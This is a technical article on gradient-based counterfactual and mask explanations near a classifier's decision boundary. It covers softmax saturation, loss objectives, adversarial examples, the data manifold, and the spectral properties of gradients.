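# Gradient-based counterfactual and mask explanations near a classifier's decision boundary

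## Counterfactuals, masks and the decision boundary

A classifier sorts inputs into classes, for example photographs into "smiling" and "not smiling", or loan applications into "accept" and "refuse". Many classifiers are neural networks, and nobody can tell why one made a decision by reading the millions of numbers inside it. Researchers have therefore developed other ways to explain single decisions, including two that change the input and track how the output responds. A counterfactual explanation is a changed version of the input that the classifier puts in another class, such as the same face with the corners of the mouth turned up. A mask-based explanation maps the parts of the input that one must keep to preserve the prediction, or remove to change it.

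People usually find counterfactuals and masks by following the classifier's gradients, and both searches lead to or across the decision boundary, where the predicted class changes. The classifier's response can be steep and erratic there, so an explanation found at the boundary may reflect a quirk of the network more than anything a person would recognise as a reason for the prediction.

### A smile classifier and some definitions

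In *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image-recognition network, to separate smiling faces from the rest. They used CelebA, a collection of face photographs with labels for 40 attributes.

Let x be one of these photographs, written as a long list of pixel values, and suppose the network puts it in "not smiling". That is the source class, s. "Smiling" is the target class, t, the one a counterfactual search tries to reach. The last layer of the network gives each class k a raw score, the logit:

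z_k(x) = w_k · h(x) + b_k

where h(x) is the list of features that the earlier layers compute from the photograph, and w_k and b_k are numbers fixed in training. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one:

p_k(x) = exp(z_k(x)) / Σ_j exp(z_j(x))

What decides between the two classes is the difference of their logits, the margin:

m(x) = z_s(x) − z_t(x)

With only two classes the softmax reduces to p_s(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−m(x))). A margin of 4 means 98% for "not smiling", a margin of 0 means 50%, and a margin of −1 means 27%, by which point the prediction has flipped. (Some two-class networks have a single output whose sign decides the class. That output then plays the part of the margin.)

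The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the two highest-scoring classes tie. For the smile classifier that is simply

{x : m(x) = 0}

The last item is the input gradient, which lists how fast the margin changes as each pixel value changes:

∇m(x) = (∂m/∂x_1, …, ∂m/∂x_n)

For a small enough change δ to the photograph x, m(x + δ) is roughly m(x) + ∇m(x) · δ. Training a network uses gradients with respect to its weights, but counterfactual and mask explanations keep the weights fixed and change only the input.

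### Two optimisation problems

In its simplest form a counterfactual search looks for the input x′ that solves

minimise d(x, x′) subject to class(x′) = t

where d is some measure of distance between the original and the changed version. The idea of using this as an explanation comes from Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, who had European data protection law in mind rather than image recognition. Their standard case is a loan applicant who earns £30,000, gets a refusal, and learns that an income of £45,000 would have secured the loan. She needs to know nothing about the inside of the model to use that, whether to contest the decision or to plan her next application. The notion of the "closest possible world" in which things turn out differently has a long history in philosophy, notably in David Lewis's work on counterfactual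 statements.

To compute such an x′, Wachter and his co-authors would need a condition that calculus can handle, and "the class must be t" is not one. They replaced it with a penalty:

λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where f is the model's output, y′ the output they want, and λ a weight. They minimise the sum over x′, raise λ, and repeat until the output is close enough to y′.

Learned masks date from the same year. In *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, Fong and Vedaldi (2017) objected to saliency maps, which display the gradient to show which pixels matter. Their objection is easiest to see with a linear classifier, f(x) = w · x + b. Its gradient is w for every image, so it cannot explain the decision about any particular one. They proposed deleting parts of the image and observing how the classifier's output changes.

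A mask r gives each pixel a number between 0 and 1, where 1 keeps the pixel and 0 deletes it. Something has to fill the hole, so with a filler b, such as an average colour or random noise, the masked image is

x_r = r ⊙ x + (1 − r) ⊙ b

where ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. (Fong and Vedaldi mostly blurred the region instead.) Two searches are then possible:

- Deletion: minimise the deleted area, ‖1 − r‖₁, subject to class(x_r) ≠ s.
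- Preservation: minimise the retained area, ‖r‖₁, subject to class(x_r) = s.

A deletion mask removes just enough evidence to make the classifier drop its prediction, while a preservation mask keeps just enough to maintain it. On a smiling face, one would expect either mask to select the mouth. If it selects the background, something is wrong with the classifier or the search, and telling which is much of the difficulty. Fong and Vedaldi found a harmless example in a photograph of chocolate sauce, where the mask selected the spoon instead of the jar of sauce. Covering the spoon by hand also lowered the class probability more than covering the jar. They guessed that the training photographs of chocolate sauce contained more spoons than jars, and a look at some of them seemed to confirm this.

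### Why gradients, and why the boundary

The masks that Fong and Vedaldi fitted for GoogLeNet, an image classifier, are grids of 28 by 28 cells. Even if each cell could only be on or off, there would be 2^784 possible masks, or about 10^236, far too many to search by trial and error. Because a neural network is differentiable, one backward pass gives the derivative with respect to every pixel. The search can therefore take a small step in the direction that lowers its objective, recompute the gradient, and repeat. Fong and Vedaldi took 300 such steps per mask. Wachter and colleagues found that any optimiser good enough to train the classifier seemed to work equally well for finding counterfactuals. They started each run from different random values because a gradient search can get stuck in a local minimum, where the objective is lower than at neighbouring points but not the lowest overall.

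The searches end up near the boundary because they minimise. Suppose a counterfactual x′ lies well inside the "smiling" region. Along the straight line from x′ back to the original photograph, the margin changes continuously from negative to positive, so it is zero at some point. For any ordinary distance, that point is closer to the original than x′ is, so x′ is not the closest flip. The closest one lies on the boundary, or in practice just past it.

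Minimal masks also tend to end near the decision boundary. If a deletion mask takes the image well past the boundary, one can usually restore a little of the image without changing the prediction back. A preservation mask approaches the boundary from the source side, and trimming stops when any further cut would lose the class. Fong and Vedaldi's method doesn't require the image to end near the boundary, because it minimises a weighted sum of the deleted area and the softmax probability of the class. If a slightly larger mask makes the probability much lower, it can reduce the sum and leave the masked image well beyond the boundary.

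### Counterfactual or adversarial example?

Security researchers had been solving the counterfactual problem for years before 2017, but they called the results adversarial examples and used them to fool classifiers rather than explain them. An adversarial example is an input changed in a way that people do not notice or find meaningful, but that flips the class. To make one, an attacker looks for the smallest change that produces the wrong label.

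A tiny change to every value in a photograph can be enough to move it to the decision boundary. A colour photograph of 100 by 100 pixels has 30,000 values, each between 0 and 1. Suppose the margin is 3, which means 95% confidence in "not smiling", and the gradient has an average size of 0.01 per value. If every value shifts by 0.01 in the direction that lowers the margin, and the gradient stays about the same over that distance, the margin falls by 30,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 3. The photograph is then on the decision boundary, although the mouth has not moved and hardly anybody would see a difference.

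Wachter and colleagues called an adversarial perturbation "a counterfactual by a different name", but gave two reasons for thinking their own proposal was different. They said that the attacks used unsuitable distance measures, which spread tiny changes over many variables instead of altering a few, and that the resulting images lay slightly outside the space of real images. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, reject both reasons. Changing one pixel is often enough to fool an image classifier, and that change is sparse and plainly visible but still explains nothing. Adversarial images can also exist in the real world, since some still fool a classifier after being printed and photographed with a poor camera. Browne and Swift argue that the two procedures are formally the same, and that the difference lies in whether the inputs mean something to people, as income does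 to a loan applicant and the brightness of a single pixel does not.

Whether the changed features are meaningful seems to separate counterfactuals from adversarial examples in most cases, but not all. In *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, Freiesleben (2020) describes a loan applicant who gets credit by claiming two more pets than she owns. The number of pets is a meaningful variable, but the trick is still adversarial. Freiesleben distinguishes the two by misclassification. He defines a counterfactual as the closest input with a different label, right or wrong, and an adversarial example as any nearby input with a different label that is wrong, so one input can be both. A perfect image classifier would still have counterfactuals, such as a 9 that resembles a given 3, but it would have no adversarial examples because it never misclassifies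 an image.

Freiesleben's criterion works well for some changes to the smile classifier's input. A face with a faint pattern over it is still not smiling, so the label "smiling" is an error, whereas a face with a redrawn mouth really does smile. Bender and colleagues also built a version of CelebA in which a small copyright tag in the corner of the photographs correlates with the smiling label, and a network trained on it can come to rely on the tag. If a search flips the class by changing the tag and leaving the mouth alone, the new label is wrong, so the picture is adversarial by Freiesleben's definition if the change is small enough. The picture is also a very useful explanation, because anyone can see the tag and understand what the network has learned. A picture's value as an explanation therefore seems to be a separate matter from whether the classifier labels it correctly.

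In practice, a change to the input counts as an explanation if it is realistic and a person can make sense of it. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) says that adversarial images often achieve validity (the class flips) and proximity (the change is small) but lack plausibility. The basic optimisation problem does not require plausibility. In *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021) worked out conditions under which popular counterfactual and adversarial methods are equivalent, derived upper bounds on how far apart their solutions can lie, and checked the bounds on real datasets.

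Masks can have the same problem. When Fong and Vedaldi ran their search without safeguards, one mask consisted of structured swirls along the rim of a cup instead of covering the cup.

### The data manifold

The literature describes realistic inputs geometrically, as those that lie on the data manifold, a small part of input space. Almost every possible list of 30,000 pixel values looks like static. Images of faces lie on a thin sheet within the space of all such lists. Opening the mouth or turning the head moves an image along the sheet, while other changes to its pixels can move it off.

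Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *LeapFactual*, illustrate the problem in two dimensions, with all the real data on a single curve in a plane. The network's learned boundary crosses the curve but also runs through the empty plane on either side, where no training example constrained it. From a given point on the curve, the shortest way across the boundary may well be a small step off the curve, which produces an adversarial example. The desired counterfactual comes from taking the longer path along the curve, through realistic inputs, until the class changes.

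Freiesleben argues that in image classification, the nearest input with a different label is likely to be one on which the network is unreliable. Training images occupy a tiny part of the input space, and images of different classes lie far apart. The network still assigns one of a few labels to everything in between, including inputs unlike any it was trained on. He adds that the dangerous cases are often realistic images that happened to be missing from the training data, not just static.

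In *Gradient-based Counterfactual Explanations using Tractable Probabilistic Models*, Shao and Kersting (2022) turn a handwritten 1 into a 7 in two separate gradient steps, which makes the effect of each visible. The first step changes the image so that the classifier labels it a 7, but the result looks like neither digit. The second moves up the gradient of a model that estimates how probable each image is, and produces a recognisable 7.

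Counterfactuals for tabular data can also leave the data manifold. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grade-point average and entrance exam score, then searched for the nearest input with an average predicted grade. The data record race as 0 or 1, but for one student the search returned −1.0. When they restricted race to 0 or 1, the search raised the same student's grade-point average from 2.7 to 8.4, on a scale that normally stops at 4. When they divided each variable by its spread in the data, the search returned a grade-point average of 2.9 and instead raised the exam score from 18.3 to 34.1. A better distance measure can therefore help considerably when there are three variables. Wachter and colleagues were more cautious about images, writing that counterfactuals would need further research into the structure of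 such data before anyone could rely on them as explanations.

The usual remedy is to write the manifold, M, into the problem, as Bender and colleagues do when they state the standard formulation:

minimise d(x, x′) subject to class(x′) = t and x′ ∈ M

They also argue that staying on the data manifold is not enough, because a classifier can have spurious local quirks along the manifold as well as off it, and a search for the smallest change will exploit them. Their example is a face on the boundary between smiling and serious. Slight changes to a combination of unrelated pixels will change its classification, and the result can still be a realistic photograph of a face. It would be more useful to change the mouth clearly and leave everything else alone, even though that is a larger change.

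How far we can trust an explanation found this way depends on the size and direction of the gradient. The softmax can make the gradient vanish far from the boundary and grow sharply close to it. The gradient's direction is also unreliable if it changes sharply over distances too small to be meaningful. Even if the search finds a realistic input just across the boundary, we still have to work out what we can learn about the model from that input.

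## How the softmax changes the gradient on the way to the boundary

When a classifier assigns nearly all the probability to one class, small changes in the input hardly change its class probabilities. The logits may change as much as they do anywhere else, but the softmax shrinks the effect on the probabilities.

### The gradient of a class probability

Suppose one logit z_j rises slightly while the others stay fixed. Differentiating the softmax gives the effect on the probability of class k:

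∂p_k/∂z_j = p_k (1 − p_k) if j = k

∂p_k/∂z_j = −p_k p_j if j ≠ k

A class gains probability when its own logit rises and loses some when a rival's logit rises, because the probabilities have to sum to one. Each logit in turn depends on the pixels, and adding up the effects through all the logits gives the gradient with respect to the input:

∇p_k = p_k Σ_{j≠k} p_j (∇z_k − ∇z_j)

With only a source class and a target class, the sum has a single term. Writing p for the source-class probability p_s,

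∇p = p (1 − p) ∇m

and the gradient of the target-class probability is the same with the opposite sign. The margin alone determines the direction of the gradient, and the softmax only changes its length.

| Margin m | Source-class probability p | p (1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.000045 |
| 5 | 0.9933 | 0.0066 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.105 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

If the size of ∇m stays constant, the gradient of the probability grows about 5,500-fold between a margin of 10 and the boundary. This assumption is roughly right for small networks. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) took 1,000 test images each from MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes) and moved in a straight line from each image to an adversarial version of it. The target logit changed almost linearly along the line (correlation above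 0.9), so the target probability followed the S-shaped curve in the table.

Training produces large margins because most classifiers learn by minimising cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability they give the correct class, and this loss keeps falling as the margin grows. Theobald, Pennerath and colleagues (2022) point out in *Clarity* that the loss therefore favours the steepest possible transitions between classes, unless something strongly restrains the weights. They plotted the target probability along paths between images of two different digits for 50 classifiers. The curves ran flat near 0, rose steeply and ran flat again near 1, a pattern they call the "plateau effect".

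### Four objectives

A counterfactual search can avoid much of this by optimizing something other than the probability. Four objectives are common, and one can compare them by their pull, which is how much the objective improves per unit of margin. This number multiplies ∇m in each step.

- Target probability: maximise p_t. The pull is p_t (1 − p_t).
- Squared error: minimise (1 − p_t)². The pull is 2 p_t (1 − p_t)².
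- Cross-entropy: minimise −log p_t. The pull is 1 − p_t, which with two classes is the source-class probability.
- Hinge loss: minimise max(0, m + κ). The pull is 1 until the margin reaches −κ, and then 0.

| Margin | Target probability | Squared error | Cross-entropy | Hinge (κ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.000045 | 0.000091 | 0.99995 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.0066 | 0.013 | 0.993 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.105 | 0.185 | 0.881 | 1 |
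| 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |
| −2 | 0.105 | 0.025 | 0.119 | 0 |

Squared error saturates at the start, as the plain probability does. Its gradient is largest at a target probability of 1/3, where the margin is about 0.69, just before the boundary. The cross-entropy gradient, by contrast, is strong far before the boundary and fades after the flip.

Fong and Vedaldi's deletion masks minimise the softmax probability of the source class, so they have the pull shown in the "target probability" column. Wachter and colleagues use squared error, but their desired output is not always 1. For a network that predicts the risk of diabetes for women of Pima heritage, they ask what would bring a woman's score to 0.5. With that target, the pull shrinks to zero on the boundary, and the counterfactuals they print have scores of 0.51. *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (2021) lists squared error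 for three of the four counterfactual methods it examines.

The fourth is DiCE, which generates several different counterfactuals at once and uses a hinge loss. *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations* (2019), which introduced DiCE, argues against squared error because it penalises any distance from a probability of 1, although a valid counterfactual only has to pass the threshold. Pushing the output to 1 encourages large changes to the input, which are harder for a person to act on. When the desired class is 1, DiCE's loss is max(0, 1 − logit), which reaches zero at a logit of 1, or 73% confidence, somewhat past the boundary. *Generating Feasible and Plausible Counterfactual Explanations for Outcome Prediction of Business Processes* (2024) uses the same loss for the same reason in its version of REVISE, a method that searches among the outputs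 of a generative model.

According to Theobald and colleagues, most counterfactual methods, including the original REVISE, use cross-entropy. *Explaining Black-Box Models through Counterfactuals* (2023) calls both cross-entropy and hinge loss conventional, and notes that implementations usually compute them from the logits because this is more numerically stable. If p_t is so small that the computer rounds it to zero, the cross-entropy −log p_t becomes infinite. Computing it from the logits as log Σ_j exp(z_j − z_t) avoids this.

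Carlini and Wagner ran the most direct comparison, though for adversarial examples. They tried seven objectives on 1,000 MNIST digits and chose a hinge loss that compares the target logit with the highest other logit. In their average case, with the setup they adopted, this loss always found an adversarial example, at a mean distance of 3.47. An objective based on the logarithm of the target probability also always succeeded, at a slightly larger mean distance of 3.58. Three objectives based on plain probabilities succeeded only 44% to 55% of the time. These results are roughly what we would expect from the table.

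One of their results seems to contradict it, however. They found cross-entropy the worst of the seven, and report that its gradient averaged 2⁻²⁰, about a millionth, around the original image and 1/2 at the closest adversarial example. These figures fit an attack that raises the cross-entropy of the source class, because lowering log p_s has a pull of 1 − p_s, which is tiny at first and exactly 1/2 on a two-class boundary. They can't come from the cross-entropy of the target class, whose pull is close to 1 at the start. *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods* (2020) writes the source-class objective as one minus the loss on the correct class, and warns that it can fail for lack of gradient. So whether a "cross-entropy" objective saturates at the start of the search depends on whether it uses the probability of the source class or the target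 class.

### What saturation does to the step size

In the simplest case, the margin falls by 1 for every unit of distance the search moves. The search starts at a margin of 10 and follows the gradient of the target probability, with a fixed step size that lowers the margin by 0.1 per step at the boundary. It needs about 55,000 steps to get there, and some 35,000 of them are spent bringing the margin down from 10 to 9. A step size that gives 0.1 per step at the start would lower the margin by about 550 in a single step near the boundary. If the search uses the cross-entropy of the target class instead, with a step size that again gives 0.1 at the boundary, it takes about 55 steps.

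Many searches use Adam, an optimiser that divides each step by a running average of recent gradient sizes. This removes much of the difficulty when the search optimises only the probability. It helps less when the objective also contains a distance penalty, because only the class term saturates, so the balance between the two terms shifts during the search. Carlini and Wagner had this problem even with Adam. To move the image at all, they had to multiply the class term by a weight larger than the inverse of its gradient, and for one probability-based objective that weight averaged about a million. A little way from the original image, the gradient is far larger but the weight stays the same, so the distance term has almost no influence on the search's direction. The hinge loss on logits avoids this because its gradient with respect to the logit difference stays at 1 until the predicted class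 changes.

### A third class

With more than two classes, the softmax changes the direction of the gradient as well as its length. Suppose the smile classifier had a third class, "face covered", and gave a photograph 90% for "not smiling", 9% for "face covered" and 1% for "smiling". The gradient of the source probability is then

∇p_s = 0.90 × [0.09 (∇z_s − ∇z_covered) + 0.01 (∇z_s − ∇z_smiling)]

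"Face covered" has nine times the weight of "smiling". A search whose only objective is to lower the source probability will probably paint something over the face.

Naming a target class helps, but it doesn't remove the third class from the calculation. If the search strays into a region where "face covered" has 98% and the other two have 1% each, the gradient of the target probability is

∇p_smiling = 0.01 × [0.98 (∇z_smiling − ∇z_covered) + 0.01 (∇z_smiling − ∇z_s)]

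The multiplier is now about 0.01, against 0.25 on a two-class boundary, and the gradient points almost entirely towards uncovering the face. The network may even score "smiling" and "not smiling" equally, making the margin between them zero, while the photograph is still far from the decision boundary. Cao and colleagues say that vanishing gradients get worse with many classes for a similar reason, because the path from source to target can cross the regions of other classes. They add that most optimisation-based methods handle only two classes or have to split the task into two-class problems.

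Carlini and Wagner's hinge loss compares the target class's score with the highest score among the other classes, so its gradient doesn't fade in a third class's region. But the gradient changes direction abruptly when a different one of those classes becomes the highest-scoring, whereas the softmax blends their contributions gradually.

### Temperature and saturated softmaxes

Dividing every logit by a number T, the temperature, before the softmax makes the probabilities less extreme when T is above 1. In the two-class case the gradient becomes

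∇p = (1/T) p (1 − p) ∇m, with p = 1 / (1 + exp(−m/T))

At T = 5, the multiplier is 0.021 at a margin of 10 and 0.05 on the boundary, a 2.4-fold increase compared with 5,500-fold at T = 1. The boundary doesn't move, because dividing all the logits by the same positive number leaves their order unchanged. A temperature below 1 makes the plateau flatter and the transition steeper.

Defensive distillation, a technique for making classifiers harder to fool, shows how temperature can distort the gradient. It trains a network at a high temperature, trains a second network at the same temperature to reproduce the first one's probabilities, and then runs the second at T = 1. Carlini and Wagner found that training at T = 100 raised the average size of the logits from 5.8 to 482. In most cases the probabilities of the losing classes became so small that 32-bit arithmetic rounded them to zero, which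 made the gradients zero too. On MNIST, the success rate of an earlier attack had fallen from 91% at T = 1 to 0.5% at T = 100. Their own attack, which used the logits, succeeded every time, and the distance to the adversarial examples had practically no correlation with the temperature (−0.05), so the decision boundary was about as close as before. A vanishing probability gradient is therefore poor evidence that an input is far from the boundary.

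Dividing the logits by T again restored the gradient for one of the older attacks but did not help another, the fast gradient sign method. The researchers could not explain why it did not help.

Language models have the same problem in their attention layers, which compare a query vector at one position in the text with key vectors at other positions. A softmax turns the resulting scores into attention weights. When only one key varies, this softmax reduces to the same S-curve as for two classes. To find out which internal components matter, researchers replace a component's value with the one it has on a different prompt and measure the effect on the output. Doing this for every component takes a lot of compute, so they often estimate the effect from a gradient. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, found that the estimate misses many important queries and keys. The attention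 weight is nearly 0 or 1, so its gradient is tiny, but the actual replacement changes the score enough to leave the flat part of the curve. They therefore recompute the attention softmax exactly and use the gradient only for what comes after it. This takes less compute than two extra runs of the model. On one set of prompts for Pythia-12B, a model with 12 billion parameters, it accounted for most of their improvement.

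*Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) estimates the width of the plateau. A small attention weight α becomes large only once the score has changed by about log(1/α), which is roughly 7 for a weight of 0.001.

It is less clear how much of the total error comes from saturation. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, attribute most of the error to nonlinearities in the rest of the network rather than at the component itself. They propose adding a second-order term to the estimate, which cut the error considerably in their tests. The term should help little on a deep plateau, where the second derivative is as small as the first. For example, when a score change of 10 raises an attention weight from 0.000045 to 0.5, the first-order estimate of the rise is 0.00045, and adding the second-order term brings it to 0.0027. Their multi-step version, which splits the change into several steps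 and recomputes the derivatives at each, should do better. *Beyond Patching* (2026) describes a similar remedy, averaging the gradient along a path between the two prompts.

### Logits or probabilities?

People who make heat maps of a classifier's decision have disagreed since at least 2013 about whether to differentiate the logits or the probabilities. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) maximised a class's logit to generate an image that represents the class as the network has learned it. They reasoned that a search can raise the probability of a class just by lowering the scores of the others, so the image might show little of the class itself. They also tried maximising the probability, but the images were less striking.

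Saturation is another reason to use logits, as is the ambiguity of a change in probability. *A New Method to Visualize Deep Neural Networks* (2016) notes that a class may lose probability because the evidence for it has weakened or because a different class has become more likely. In a photograph of elephants, for example, the three highest-scoring classes are all kinds of elephant. Heat maps for similar classes look much alike when made from logits but rather different when made from probabilities.

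A counterfactual needs to explain why the network assigned an image to one class rather than a similar one, such as one kind of elephant rather than another. Features that indicate an elephant in general don't explain that. The classifier's decision depends only on how the logits compare, and a single logit can change for reasons unrelated to the decision. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates this by altering a network to add the same amount to every logit, where the amount depends on one corner of the last pooling layer. This badly distorts a logit heat map that should locate a soccer ball, but it doesn't change the probabilities or their heat map.

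*Score-CAM* (2019), a method that builds heat maps from class scores without using gradients, gives a less artificial example. On a photograph of a dog and a cat, its map for "cat" highlights both animals if it uses logits and mainly the cat if it uses probabilities. For the related method Grad-CAM, *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) proves that the probability map for a class is a weighted sum of the differences between its logit map and those of the other classes, which is the same form as the many-class gradient above. This formula would account for the Score-CAM result, because subtracting the dog's map from the cat's removes the dog.

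Measured results don't settle whether to use the gradients of logits or of probabilities. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) found that logits gave better localisation for methods that use gradients directly or average them along a path, whereas Grad-CAM-family methods did better with probabilities. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) generally favours probabilities, except for methods prone to vanishing gradients, and suggests the logarithm of the probability as a third option.

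The margin seems the better choice for a counterfactual search, because anything the network adds to both logits cancels out and there is no softmax to saturate. With two classes, heat maps of the margin and the probability are identical once both have the same scale. The log-probability of an unlikely target class is nearly as good as the margin. Log-probability is much less useful for explaining a confident prediction of class s, because the gradient of log p_s shrinks along with 1 − p_s.

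### Curvature on the boundary

How steady the gradient is from one step to the next depends on the second derivative. For two classes, differentiating p (1 − p) ∇m once more gives

∇²p = p (1 − p) ∇²m + p (1 − p)(1 − 2p) ∇m ∇mᵀ

Here ∇²m, the Hessian of the margin, describes how the network's own gradient turns and stretches as the input moves. The other term comes from the bend in the S-curve and acts only along the direction of ∇m. At a margin of 10 both multipliers are about 0.000045 in size. At a margin of 2 they are 0.105 and −0.080. On the boundary 1 − 2p is zero, the softmax's bend drops out, and what remains is

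∇²p = ¼ ∇²m

The network's own curvature, ∇²m, has its greatest weight at the boundary. Gradient descent with a fixed step is stable near a minimum only if the step size times the largest curvature stays below 2. When the weight on ∇²m grows 5,500-fold, the largest safe step shrinks by roughly the same factor. A step size that was harmless on the plateau can therefore make the search jump back and forth across the boundary, with a noticeably different gradient each time.

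The network itself is not necessarily more erratic at the boundary. The multiplier p (1 − p) scales the gradient and its changes equally, so a search that used only the gradient's direction would be just as unsteady at a margin of 10 if ∇m varied as much there. The argument also applies only to objectives based on the probability itself. If the search follows the margin, ∇²m has a weight of 1 everywhere. With the cross-entropy of the target class, the weight is p, which is nearly 1 at the start and 1/2 on the boundary. Both of these objectives avoid the plateau, but the network's curvature affects their gradients from the first step.

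In many networks this curvature takes the form of sudden jumps in ∇m. Wang, Fredrikson and Datta (2021), in *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal*, describe this for networks of ReLU units, which output zero for a negative input and pass a positive one on unchanged. Such a network divides the input space into flat-sided regions and is exactly linear inside each. The Hessian of the margin is therefore zero within a region, and ∇m jumps where the input crosses into another region. The softmax scales these jumps just as it scales smooth curvature. The gradient of the probability changes by a quarter of the jump in ∇m on the boundary, and by about 1/22,000 of it at a margin of 10. The size and spacing of the jumps depend on the layers before the softmax.

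## Why gradients change erratically over small distances

A classifier's accuracy depends only on which class has the highest logit. Training moves the margin to the correct side of zero at the training examples, but does little to directly control how the margin slopes from one input to the next. A network can therefore classify nearly every input correctly even if its gradient points in almost random directions.

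### A small ripple on the margin

Suppose the input is a single number x between −1 and 1, and the source class is the right answer whenever x is positive. The margin m(x) = x classifies every input correctly and has a slope of 1 everywhere. Now add a ripple:

m(x) = x + 0.01 sin(500x)

The ripple is at most 0.01 high, so it can only change the class where x is within 0.01 of zero. In that strip the margin crosses zero five times instead of once, at 0 and at about ±0.0082 and ±0.0098. The classifier is wrong only between 0.0082 and 0.0098 and between −0.0098 and −0.0082. If the inputs are spread evenly over the range, its accuracy is still 99.84%.

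The ripple has a much larger effect on the slope:

m′(x) = 1 + 5 cos(500x)

The slope runs from 6 to −4 and back every 0.0126. It is negative, and so points the wrong way, at about 44% of points. It isn't close to 1 at any of the five crossings. It is 6 at the middle one, about −1.9 at the two on either side, and about 2.0 at the outermost two. An explanation based on the gradient at any of these crossings would either exaggerate the effect of x or reverse it.

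The derivative of a sin(kx) is ak cos(kx), so differentiation multiplies the amplitude of a wave of frequency k by k. The ripple in the example has a height of only 0.01, but its frequency of 500 gives it a slope of up to 5. A ripple with a tenth of the height and ten times the frequency would disturb the slope just as much and be even harder to notice in the output. Between −1 and 1, the example's ripple accounts for about 0.015% of the variance of the margin but 93% of its mean squared slope.

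### The gradient as a high-pass filter

*On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour, 2025) extends this argument to classifiers in general. It uses the Fourier transform to write f(x), the log-probability of a class, as a sum of waves. The frequency ω of a wave is the number of cycles it completes as the value of a pixel rises by one unit, and f̂(ω) is its amplitude. Differentiating f multiplies each amplitude by i2πω, where 2πω is the factor k from the ripple example.

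One of their two theorems is that the gradient is a high-pass filter. By their definition, the factor by which it multiplies each frequency component must fall below any chosen threshold once the frequency is low enough. The proof takes one line, because this factor is proportional to the frequency ω. The theorem holds for any classifier with a Fourier transform, but we can't use it to predict how noisy a particular gradient will be, because that depends on how much high-frequency variation the network contains for the gradient to amplify.

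The other theorem concerns methods that average the gradient over randomly perturbed copies of the input, such as SmoothGrad, which adds Gaussian noise. If p is the distribution of the perturbed copies and p̂ its Fourier transform, the average gradient is

E[∇f(x̃)] = ∫ i2πω f̂(ω) p̂(ω) dω

By the Riemann–Lebesgue lemma, p̂(ω) tends to zero at high frequencies whenever p has a density. Averaging over random perturbations therefore acts as a low-pass filter. For Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, averaging multiplies the amplitude of a wave of frequency k by exp(−k²σ²/2). In the ripple example, the slope ranges from −4 to 6 before averaging and from 0.78 to 1.22 after averaging with σ = 0.005.

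Differentiation and Gaussian noise together multiply each wave by k exp(−k²σ²/2), which is largest at k = 1/σ. They act as a band-pass filter, which gives the most weight to a middle range of frequencies, and changing the noise level σ moves that range. Suppose two pixels contribute waves of equal height to the output, one at k = 10 and the other at k = 100. With σ = 0.001, the second pixel gets about ten times the weight of the first, and with σ = 0.05 it gets practically none. Mehrpanah and his co-authors show heat maps for ResNet-50, a 50-layer network related to the smile classifier's, in which some pixels' attributions change sign as the noise level changes.

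The theorems depend on the assumption that the network's response to a distribution of perturbed inputs is the weighted sum of its responses to the individual inputs. The researchers call this a strong assumption and defend it only for small neighbourhoods. They also state their low-pass theorem for "any perturbation", but the proof requires the perturbation's distribution to have a density. A mask that switches each pixel between two fixed values has no density, so the Fourier transform of its distribution need not decay at high frequencies.

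Their treatment of squared gradients, which they recommend over plain ones, has a more serious problem. They derive a formula in which noise also damps the high frequencies of the average squared gradient. The ripple is a counterexample. Averaging (1 + 5 cos(500x))² over many cycles gives 13.5, of which the ripple contributes 12.5, because its positive and negative swings no longer cancel once squared. They seem to confuse the average of the squared gradient with the squared size of an averaged gradient. The low-pass result holds for averages of plain gradients, but not for averages of squared ones.

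The experiments favour squared gradients. One test inserts an image's pixels in order of supposed importance and measures how quickly the class probability rises. On 10,000 ImageNet photographs, with a vision transformer (an image classifier built from attention layers), squaring raised SmoothGrad's score from 0.230 to 0.375. In the reverse test, which deletes pixels and where lower scores are better, squaring made hardly any difference (0.213 against 0.209). Both tests compare ways of ranking pixels without measuring how much high-frequency variation the classifiers contain, so they are weak evidence for the theorems.

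Mehrpanah and colleagues also describe the gradient as amplifying small jitters in the decision boundary, but neither theorem mentions the boundary. Both apply equally to an input that the network classifies with 99.9% confidence.

### Linear regions and shattered gradients

A network of ReLU units can't produce a smooth sine wave, but it can approximate one with a zigzag, made of straight pieces that meet at kinks. In many dimensions the pieces become the flat-sided linear regions of the previous section. For a fully connected network with L hidden layers, the gradient of the margin within a region is

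∇m = W₁ᵀ D₁ W₂ᵀ D₂ … W_Lᵀ D_L (w_s − w_t)

Here W₁ to W_L are the weight matrices of the hidden layers, and w_s and w_t are the output weights of the source and target classes. Each D is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every unit in that layer that is on and a 0 for every unit that is off. When the input crosses from one region into the next, a unit switches on or off and its entry in D changes, so every path through that unit enters or leaves the gradient at once. The margin stays continuous because the unit's output is zero at the crossing.

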